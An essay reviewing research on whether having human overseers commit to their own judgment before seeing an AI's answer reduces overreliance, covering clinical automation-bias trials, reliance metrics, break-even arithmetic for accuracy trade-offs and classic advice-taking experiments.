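# Whether Making Overseers Commit to Their Own Judgment First Improves AI Oversight

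## What it means to commit first, and how its effect is measured

People who check an AI system's work often accept its mistakes. These overseers include physicians reviewing suggested diagnoses, programmers reviewing generated code, and paid raters scoring a chatbot's answers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that this arrangement assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. One proposed remedy, the commit-first procedure, changes only the order of events. The overseer records a judgment before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it. In the AI-first procedure, the overseer sees the AI's output before the case or together with it.

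A trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023 shows how much bad AI suggestions can reduce clinicians' accuracy. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, along with an AI model's rating of whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Ratings from a reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heatmap also marked the part of the chest X-ray behind the rating. Ratings from models deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Clinicians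 did not regain the lost accuracy when they also saw these models' heatmaps, even though the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

Training in AI does not seem to make people immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026), reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after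 statistical adjustment.

That average probably understates the effect of a single planted error. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the controls on the three unaltered cases, it averaged only about 62% on the three altered ones. Consulting ChatGPT was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so, which means the scores include people who never saw the advice. The trial had no group working without AI, and everybody took the course, so we can't tell whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the training helped. Neither trial tested commit-first, but they do show that the problem is real and large enough to be worth a remedy.

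### The vocabulary of the problem

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse when writing about automation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a programmer in a hurry may have little trust in a coding assistant but merge its insecure code anyway.

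One explanation for overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Another is *anchoring*, the pull of the first answer a person considers on their final judgment. These explanations lead to different expectations of commit-first. If reviewers accept wrong answers because they never search, making them search should help directly. If they accept wrong answers because they anchor on the first one they see, committing first only replaces the AI's answer with their own as the anchor. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke describe how someone who must predict first is then anchored in that prediction when making sense of the AI's output. This helps people keep a correct prediction when the AI is wrong, but it also makes a wrong prediction harder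 to correct.

Commit-first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which covers any step that makes a person think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians could learn to monitor their own reasoning and develop strategies to prevent these errors. Croskerry's version relied on clinicians to apply the strategies themselves, while later versions built forcing into the procedure as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

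Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI interfaces. They reasoned that people rarely analyse each recommendation, because analysis takes effort, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good, a habit that an interface could interrupt. They built three designs, which together reduced overreliance in their experiment. One showed the AI's suggestion only on request, one delayed it by 30 seconds, and one, called "update", asked for a decision before showing the suggestion and then allowed a change. Only "update" is commit-first. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, include a fourth design, in which the person gets the AI's explanation but no recommendation. They call commit-first "human-first". A finding that "cognitive forcing works" may therefore reflect the delay or on-request designs, so the effect of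 a recorded first judgment can only be learned from separate results for each design.

### One case in two orders

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from Qazi's trial. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerve to muscle. The altered AI suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The suggestion cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, but the physicians' file contained no such test.

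Suppose a physician sees this case AI-first, with ALS suggested on the screen before she has weighed any of the evidence. ALS also causes weakness and trouble swallowing, so when she checks the suggestion against the case, she finds symptoms that fit, and the electromyogram seems to settle any remaining doubt. She now weighs the eyelids and the antibodies with a diagnosis already in mind, and they have to be convincing enough to change it. She may still catch the error, but she has to notice that a test is missing, and she has no particular reason to look for it.

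Under commit-first, she gets the same file without the suggestion. The eyelids, the daily pattern and the antibodies point to myasthenia gravis, so she types that. Then she sees the suggestion, which is ALS. She now has a disagreement to resolve, and changing her answer would mean explaining away the antibodies. The strongest argument for changing is the electromyogram, so she looks for it in the file and finds that it is missing.

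Committing first helps the physician in this example. A less experienced physician might have typed ALS herself, and the AI's agreement would then have made her more sure of a mistake. Or she might have typed ALS, seen the AI correctly suggest myasthenia gravis, and stuck to her own answer because she had put it on record. Qazi and colleagues did not compare these two orders, so the walk-through illustrates how the procedure is supposed to work but isn't evidence that it does.

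### Three things to hold back

In the diagnostic case, the procedure withholds *the AI's answer to the task*. The physician and the AI both answer the question "what does this patient have?", so their answers can be compared directly. Most of the experimental evidence concerns this arrangement. AI oversight also involves two other arrangements, and the results may not carry over to them.

The AI may instead be assessing *someone else's work*. For example, an AI reviewer may critique a programmer's patch, or one model may label another model's answer safe. To commit first, the overseer reads the patch or answer and records a verdict, and perhaps a list of faults, before opening the AI's assessment. The AI can miss a fault or invent one. Unlike a bare answer, a critique can also point to a line the overseer overlooked, which she can then check for herself. Holding the critique back therefore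 delays useful information as well as a possible anchor.

A preference rater scores or compares model responses to produce data for training or evaluating a model. For such a rater, the material withheld at first may be the responses themselves. The rater can't score a response before reading it, but can first work out an answer to the user's question and then read the responses with that answer at hand. This is much more demanding than giving a provisional verdict, because the rater has to do the task. A rater whose own answer is wrong may mark down a correct response, and one who can't answer the question has nothing to commit to. The rater might also receive an AI critique of each response, and a procedure could withhold the critique, the responses, or both in turn, so the description "raters judged first" can't be interpreted without knowing which was withheld.

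### Counting the effect

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that overall accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 studies they reviewed, but it can hide how often overseers catch the AI's errors. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. Under one procedure, reviewers are right on 76 of the cases the AI got right and 6 of the 20 it got wrong. Under another, they are right on 70 and 12. Both groups score 82%, but the second caught twice as many of the AI's errors and rejected 10 correct answers instead of 4. Studies therefore need to report accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong.

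Separate figures also let a reader reweight the results to a realistic AI error rate, which a single average does not allow. This matters because experimenters choose how often their AI errs. Qazi planted errors in half of one group's cases, probably far more often than any hospital would tolerate in a product.

A finer measure looks at what people do after a disagreement. When the first judgment and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right, four things can happen. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set them out as follows, using a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues:

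| First judgment | AI's answer | What the person does | Name of the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | wrong | keeps own answer | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | switches | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | switches | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | keeps own answer | incorrect self-reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they give up for correct advice. A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both. A plain switching rate is much less informative, because someone who switches in half of all disagreements might be switching only when the advice is right or only when it is wrong.

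"Over-reliance" in this table has a narrower meaning than usual. It counts only cases where the person had the right answer and dropped it. Von Felten and colleagues note that when the first judgment and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Two people who both write ALS for the woman with drooping eyelids may have made the same mistake independently. This is one reason to measure the *unassisted baseline*, how accurate the same people are without AI help, on the items the AI gets wrong. Some errors on those items look like deference to the AI but happen because the case is hard.

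Researchers also can't use these switching measures to compare commit-first with AI-first, because the measures require a first judgment and people in AI-first don't make one. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies had people decide before seeing the advice, largely because the measures require it. A study in which everyone commits first can describe switching in detail, but it can't show whether committing first helped, because nobody did the task the other way. To compare the two orders, researchers need final accuracy on both kinds of item, ideally with a third group that has no AI.

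For numerical judgments the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example with flight distances. Someone estimates the distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The estimate has moved 50 of a possible 100 km, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Occasionally someone overshoots the advice, and researchers commonly set those values to 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

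The weight doesn't measure whether people were right to move. Moving to 450 km would give a weight of 0.5 whether the real distance were 500 km, making the move an improvement, or 400 km, making it a mistake. The weight does show how closely people stick to their own first number. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own estimate among several proposed reasons for sticking to the first number. Committing first could therefore lead overseers to rely too little on AI advice.

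### Two standards of success

If commit-first raises accuracy over AI-first, whether that is good enough depends on whether the result has to beat the AI alone or the person alone. The AI alone is usually the stricter standard. If the person and the AI together are less accurate than the AI, the reviewer has changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and on accuracy alone it would be better to use the AI without her. If the person does worse with the AI than without it, the AI has damaged the check it was meant to support.

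*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls AI help that improves human decisions "augmentation" and help that degrades them "impairment". "Complementarity" means that the assisted person outperforms both the AI and the unassisted person, which is what most people have in mind when they recommend keeping a human in the loop.

A team can meet the looser standard by doing better than people alone, yet miss the stricter one by doing worse than the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as the typical pattern in earlier research. In the randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians who used a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Jabbour's clinicians did worse with biased predictions than with no AI help. We can't say whether Qazi's physicians did better than physicians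 working alone, because the trial had no unassisted group.

The right standard for oversight depends partly on how much harm different errors do. If all errors are equally harmful, it is hard to justify a reviewer who, working with the AI, is no more accurate than the AI alone. But a hospital or an AI developer may keep a reviewer mainly to catch the rare output that would do serious harm, and may accept some lost accuracy on ordinary cases. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a clinical system is useful to clinicians. That is a fair criticism of how whole products are evaluated. For the narrower question of whether committing first helps people catch errors, the most direct evidence available is still the number of items they get right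 when the AI is wrong, provided the study also counts the items they get wrong when the AI is right.

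## When a first judgment should help: a simple model

Committing first should help on the items an AI gets wrong and may hurt on the items it gets right, so its overall effect depends on how many there are of each. Let r be the share of items the AI gets right. Suppose that switching from AI-first to commit-first raises the overseers' final accuracy by g on AI-wrong items and lowers it by l on AI-right items. AI-wrong items make up 1 − r of the total, so the gain adds (1 − r)g to overall accuracy, and the loss takes away rl:

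net change = (1 − r)g − rl

The two terms cancel when (1 − r)g = rl, which rearranges to g = r(g + l). The break-even AI accuracy is therefore

r = g ÷ (g + l)

If the AI is less accurate than this, commit-first raises overall accuracy. If it is more accurate, commit-first lowers it.

The invented reviewers who scored 82% under both procedures, AI-first and commit-first, were exactly at break-even. Switching from AI-first to commit-first raised their correct answers on the 20 AI-wrong cases from 6 to 12, so g is 30 percentage points. It lowered their correct answers on the 80 AI-right cases from 76 to 70, so l is 7.5 points. The break-even AI accuracy is g ÷ (g + l), or 30 ÷ 37.5, which is 80%, the accuracy of their AI. If g and l stay the same but the AI is right 60% of the time, commit-first raises the reviewers' accuracy from 69% to 76.5%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, commit-first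 lowers their accuracy from about 92% to 86%. Over 1,000 cases with that stronger AI, they catch 15 more of its 50 errors but get about 71 more of the other cases wrong.

This means g must be more than r ÷ (1 − r) times l. That multiple is 1.5 for an AI that is 60% accurate, 19 for one that is 95% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. If an experimenter makes the AI wrong on half the items, g only has to exceed l. A procedure can therefore succeed in the laboratory and fail with a product that rarely errs, even if people behave identically in both. Real values of g and l have to come from experiments, such as those that varied whether clinicians or the AI judged first.

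Similar arithmetic applies to whether to give people AI help at all. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer of three raters. Compared with unassisted raters, those who saw candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet did 16.1 points worse on the items Sonnet got wrong and 7.3 points better on the rest. At those rates, the help raises overall accuracy only if Sonnet is right on more than about 69% of items. It was right on 65%, and unassisted raters did slightly better overall, by 62.5% to 61.7%. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, made raters 14.4 points worse on the items Gemini got wrong and 11.5 points better on the rest, which lowers the break-even point to 56%. Gemini was right on about 63%, and the assisted raters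 did better overall. The formula recombines the same results, so it was bound to match these totals, and the comparisons were observational. But they show how two kinds of help that both made people worse at catching errors could move overall accuracy in opposite directions.

A procedure that only makes people more sceptical of the AI will tend to raise both g and l. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two sources of loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely when it disagrees with them, or they may follow it at about the right rate but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing could help with the second problem if people choose badly because they aren't motivated to process the information. That would be better, because it could raise g without raising l as much.

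### Disagreement as an alarm

Commit-first also creates a record of every case on which the person and the AI disagree, which is useful whether or not the person then revises. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on a yes/no task, a human is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, so the human is equally likely to err whether the AI is right or wrong. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, and the human is right on 40 of them. The human is also wrong on 190 of the 950 cases the AI got right, so they disagree on 230 cases, or 23%. These disagreements include 80% of the AI's errors, but the AI is wrong in only 40 of the 230, or about 17%.

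Independence is an optimistic assumption, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose instead that the human is still 80% accurate overall but right on only half of the cases the AI gets wrong.

| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong, human right (useful alarm) | 40 | 25 |
| AI right, human wrong (false alarm) | 190 | 175 |
| Both wrong (no alarm) | 10 | 25 |
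| Both right | 760 | 775 |

Disagreement now flags only half of the AI's errors, and the AI is wrong in 25 of 200 disagreements (12.5%). A manager could easily mistake the fall in the disagreement rate from 23% to 20% for progress, but the number of errors the overseer agrees with has risen from 10 to 25.

The shared-error column may still overstate how much a first judgment helps. The correlation between the human's correctness and the AI's is only about 0.17 in that column, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both are right and wrong on the same items. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and their unassisted raters were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on detecting synthetic legal evidence, reports correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between humans and any single model. Correlations between models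 were higher in both studies, at 0.60 in the first and 0.66 to 0.84 in the second. A second AI would therefore probably be worse than an equally accurate person at flagging the first AI's errors.

Some shared errors may come from training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make mistakes that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. The AI can also pick up a person's errors by seeing their answer first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a small analysis of a clinical trial in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. To keep their judgments independent, the person and the AI must each answer before seeing the other's answer.

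Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap in errors before adopting a model, by having clinicians record a diagnosis, running the model on the same information and scoring both. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone errs on 8%, the model alone on 6%, and both on 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.71%, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. They would count this against adoption, but disagreement would still reveal most of the model's errors, since the clinicians are right on 80% of them, compared with about 90% under independence. Measuring overlap precisely takes many cases. Under the strict test they suggest, a clinician-model pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

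### What to do with a disagreement

In the independent example, the AI is right in 83% of disagreements. Anyone who had to pick a side with no further information should always pick the AI's, so the first judgment would not affect the final decision. To be useful, a procedure has to separate the 40 cases where the AI is wrong from the 190 where it is right.

Under commit-first, the same person usually does this, and can reread the case and examine the AI's reasons. The job is demanding, because even a reviewer who kept all 40 correct first answers would have to give up 150 of the 190 wrong ones just to match the AI working alone.

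Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions before seeing a model's answer. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, the workers followed it 70% of the time. A statistical rule based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question followed it 92% of the time, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. The rule also used the model's measured accuracy on each question, an advantage few overseers would have.

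Revision can also go wrong because people count the same evidence twice. A physician who reads a blood test and then hears the same diagnosis from an AI that relied on that test may feel doubly sure. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this correlation neglect and shows that it can make an informative AI harmful. In the version by Kong and colleagues, if a person fully trusts the AI and already has 90% of the evidence it uses, the AI must have at least 80% as much evidence as the person before its advice improves on the person working alone. Committing first does not reveal how much evidence the two share. In the crowd workers' data, however, the overlap was small, and the workers' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight.

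A computer can instead combine the two judgments, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, taking account of how people and algorithms express confidence. The related model in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* also learns from data how strongly the two judgments are correlated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any guarantee of performance requires some such knowledge. Suppose both parties give calibrated probabilities, so that 70% of the cases they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident party, will do worse than the less accurate party in some settings, unless it essentially always follows the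 same party. A combination can avoid this problem if the parties' errors are independent or if there is a record of how their judgments go together. Another option is to let one party decide and the other override it only when completely certain, which is close to asking a human to catch only obvious mistakes.

Statistical combination has had modest results. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals and raters, and on average the combined answers were 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. Choosing perfectly between the answers of unassisted humans and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the methods could not identify the useful corrections. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people's own assessments added almost nothing once the AI decided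 the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates that the best collaboration would barely beat full automation if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o.

Another option is to send disagreements to a third reviewer who judges independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this procedure *The hybrid confirmation tree*. If humans have accuracy h and the AI has accuracy r, and all errors are independent, final accuracy is

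hr + h²(1 − r) + h(1 − h)r

The terms cover cases where the first human and the AI are both right, where only the first human is right and the second human agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second human agrees with it. For h = 0.80 and r = 0.95, the result is 94.4%, just under the AI's 95%. The second human corrects 32 of the AI's errors per 1,000 cases but overturns 38 of its correct answers. To beat the AI alone, the second human would have to be right on more than about 83% of the disputed cases, which are probably harder than average. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the procedure on six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. The procedure beat a majority vote of three humans by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it did worse than the AI alone on every dataset.

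### When some errors cost more

These comparisons count all errors equally. Let M be the harm from missing an AI error and F the harm from losing a correct AI answer. Commit-first is then worthwhile when (1 − r)gM is greater than rlF. The reviewers with the 95% accurate AI caught 15 more errors and lost about 71 correct answers, so commit-first is worthwhile for them if a missed error does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a lost correct answer. That seems plausible when a missed error means a missed cancer and a lost correct answer means an unnecessary follow-up scan. For the third reviewer, who corrects 32 errors and spoils 38 right answers, M/F only has to exceed about 1.2, although this leaves out the cost of 230 extra reviews.

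An organisation can also set the AI to reflect how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. Berger and colleagues note that if the AI calls every case positive, a case counts as negative only when both humans say so, and if it calls every case negative, a case counts as positive only when both humans say so. Settings in between trade one kind of error against the other more gradually.

When people check an AI agent's plans, approving an unsafe plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one. In Shi's study, raters' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without AI help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with AI help.

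### Where the model breaks down

The break-even formula always holds for a given set of results, but using it to predict results with another AI assumes that g and l stay the same. Kong and colleagues offer some support for this assumption, since workers behaved similarly with GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama. But a stronger AI may make only subtle errors, which would shrink g, or people may trust it so much that they stop taking their first judgment seriously. The alarm calculation also assumes that there are only two possible answers. With more, the human and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so disagreement may flag errors that the human could not have corrected.

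A large g may also have little to do with commit-first itself. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who worked on Guo's framework, argued in a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that the effect of a forcing step is an estimate of how much people improve simply by paying attention. It therefore gives a baseline for judging more elaborate aids, such as AI explanations, and is more useful as a critique of a research field than as a standalone result. If bored participants improve when something interrupts them, perhaps they weren't really making decisions before. By this reasoning, an experiment can isolate the effect of commit-first only if it also tests another interruption, such as a delay, and its results apply to oversight only if real overseers are similarly inattentive. Hullman adds that the harder problems probably involve people who reason deliberately, but from mistaken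 beliefs.

The model fails most seriously when the overseer can't do the task, a problem that grows as AI systems take on work beyond their raters' abilities. Suppose the human in the yes/no example is guessing. She disagrees with the AI in 500 of 1,000 cases and flags half of its errors, but the AI is wrong in just 5% of those disagreements. That is the same as its overall error rate, so her disagreement carries no information. If the AI's errors also tend to fool her, so that she does worse than chance on them, the AI is more likely than usual to be right when she disagrees with it.

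## Laboratory studies of how people take advice

Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before any of it came from an AI. Their standard method is the judge-advisor experiment, in which one person (the judge) must give an answer and hears someone else's view before finalizing it. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared judges who chose before hearing from their advisors with judges who heard from their advisors first. When the advisor is an AI, these arrangements are commit-first and AI-first.

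Most later researchers kept only the first arrangement. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the usual procedure, in which the judge answers, receives the advice and answers again. So only a few studies can show whether answering first helps.

### Too little weight on advice

The most consistent finding, according to *Seeking advice*, is egocentric discounting, in which people give too much weight to their own first estimate and too little to other people's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, based their account of advice-taking on this discounting and on how advisors gain a reputation. People still respond to changes in the quality of advice. In Yaniv's *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), the more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more than the less knowledgeable ones.

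To see why this is a mistake, suppose the judge and the advisor make independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low. Set the judge's own expected squared error to 1 and call the advisor's v. If the judge moves a share w of the way to the advice, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

(1 − w)² + w²v

When the advisor is as accurate as the judge (v = 1), the judge does best by moving halfway toward the advice, which cuts the squared error to 0.5. The meta-analysis of 129 datasets found that people move 37% of the way on average when the advisor is described neutrally. This gives a squared error of 0.53, only slightly higher.

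But a judge can have the same average weight and be much less accurate. If she ignores the advice half the time and moves 74% of the way toward it the other half, her squared error is 0.81, assuming she is no better than chance at knowing when to ignore it. Real judges look more like her, since *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their estimate with the advice in only a subset of cases. Discounting advice also hurts accuracy more as the advisor improves. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's (v = 0.25), a judge who always moves 37% of the way has a typical error about 31% larger than if she had copied the advice. A reviewer checking a strong AI may well be in that position.

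### Better estimates from people who had no opinion

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, make the best-known case against forming a judgment first. They asked people to estimate the calories in various foods using estimates drawn at random from earlier participants. "Full-view" participants knew which food they were judging. "Blindfolded" participants saw a letter in place of the food's name, so they could rely only on other people's estimates.

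| Study | Participants | What they had | Average error (calories) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34 | food name, own recorded estimate, five others' estimates | 76.2 |
| 1 | 33 | letter code, six others' estimates | 66.0 |
| 2 | 45 | food name and six others' estimates together | 76.0 |
| 2 | 44 | letter code, six others' estimates | 66.1 |
| 3 | 46 | food name and five others' estimates together | 78.2 |
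| 3 | 46 | letter code and five others' estimates | 63.9 |
| 3 | the same 46 | food name revealed, estimate revised | 66.2 |

In all three studies, people who did not know what they were estimating made more accurate estimates than people who did. They were also less confident (47% against 56% in the first study), presumably because they thought not knowing the item's name put them at a disadvantage.

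Advice helped the full-view participants, whose unaided first estimates in Study 1 were off by 91.2 calories, but much less than it could have. They kept their first estimate exactly in 52.5% of cases, while the blindfolded group adopted the first number on their list only 12.3% of the time. Although the full-view participants had six opinions to use, they were about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen opinions.

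These results are weaker evidence against commit-first than they seem. Only the full-view participants in Study 1 recorded a first estimate. Those in Study 2 saw the food and the advice together, as in the AI-first arrangement, and their average error was almost identical (76.0 against 76.2). This comparison across studies is rough, but it gives no sign that writing down an estimate does harm. Knowing the food was enough to produce this level of error, even without a recorded estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form estimates in their heads whether or not anyone asks for them, and then favour advice close to those estimates.

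They also doubt that anchoring explains the result, because Studies 2 and 3 had no explicit first number. They don't think people were defending a public commitment either, because the questions were neutral and everyone worked alone at a computer for a reward. In their view, people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind other people's. If so, no longer asking people to record their own judgment first would not solve the problem, but giving them the advisor's reasons might help.

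An overseer can't work blindfolded, that is, without seeing the case. The calorie guessers had five or six independent advisors whose errors partly cancelled, and their own opinion was only one more guess of about the same quality. A reviewer usually has one AI, and without the case she could only repeat its answer. The physician checking the ALS suggestion, for example, would never find out that the electromyogram was missing from the file. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that blindfolding may be less applicable in realistic settings, and that suspending judgment matters less when the decision maker knows more than her advisors.

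In Study 3, people eventually learned the food's name and could use their own knowledge. They then changed about 80% of their estimates, but their accuracy stayed about the same, while their confidence rose from 44% to 60%. They still did better than people who had seen everything at once. This gives some support for digesting a panel's advice before looking at the case. I would not extend this to a single AI, because digesting one answer means copying it down.

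### Making a choice changes how people use later evidence

Another objection to committing first comes from experiments without an advisor. Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, tested whether making a choice halfway through a task changes how people use later information. In their number task, participants watched a sequence of eight two-digit numbers. Depending on a cue, they then either decided whether the average so far was above or below 50 or just pressed the space bar. Some trials continued with eight more numbers, after which participants estimated the average of all 16.

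After making a choice, people gave the second eight numbers less weight than after pressing the bar, and Bronfman and colleagues report that this made their estimates worse. In a second experiment, with visual evidence, the bias made people less likely to revise. The researchers' modelling suggests that making a choice reduces sensitivity to new evidence in general, rather than giving the chosen side a fixed advantage.

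Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed the number data from 20 of the 21 participants, along with data from ten people who judged the direction of moving dots. They confirmed the loss of sensitivity but also found that numbers seen before the choice counted for more, so the total weight hardly changed. Final estimates tracked the true average about equally well with and without a choice, so it is doubtful that choosing made people less accurate overall. Choosing did make them favour later evidence that agreed with their choice, and this bias was strongest in the people who lost the most sensitivity overall.

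Under commit-first, the overseer examines the case and makes a choice before seeing the AI's output. If the same shift happens there, the overseer would give more weight to the case and less to the AI's output, which would raise both g and l in the break-even model.

But showing the AI's answer first doesn't avoid the bias, because an outside suggestion also affects how people weigh later evidence. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, had 30 people watch a sequence of 12 discs and estimate the central position they came from. After six discs, participants either judged whether that position was to the left or right of a line, or received a cue that they knew was 75% reliable. In both cases, they then gave more weight to discs that agreed with the choice or cue. The effect was stronger after their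 own choice, even though their choices were right less often than the cues (58.9% versus 67.1% on the close calls that the researchers analysed).

Park and colleagues also recorded brain activity during the task. The brain still registered the contrary discs precisely, but they had little influence on the final estimate. The researchers think this means people might be able to counteract the bias deliberately. An overseer has an additional advantage over someone watching discs because she can reread the file.

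### When the advice comes first

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared two orders in five studies. People either formed their own judgment and then revised it after receiving advice, or received the advice before forming an opinion.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In the first, 605 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, with a small bonus for coming within three years of the correct age. Half received advice before they saw the photo, and the other half guessed before they received advice. The experimenters presented the advice as another survey taker's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually good.

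People who got the advice first made fewer estimates close to it than people who guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this the "push-away" effect. It is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply anchored on the first number they saw.

For example, suppose two people estimate a man's age from a photo. The first learns before looking at it that a stranger guessed 40. She treats 40 as a starting point and looks for reasons to adjust it. The man's hair is thinning, so she says 44, moving away from a good answer. The second person looks at the photo and guesses 42 before learning that the stranger said 40. He takes the closeness of the two numbers as confirmation and settles on 40 or 41.

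The evidence on process fits this explanation. People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it and were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to search for additional cues. The extra searching fits poorly with the automation-bias explanation of overreliance, in which advice replaces the search for evidence. Rader and colleagues also found push-away when they used the median guess as the anchor in classic anchoring tasks, in which people say whether a quantity is above or below a given number before estimating it.

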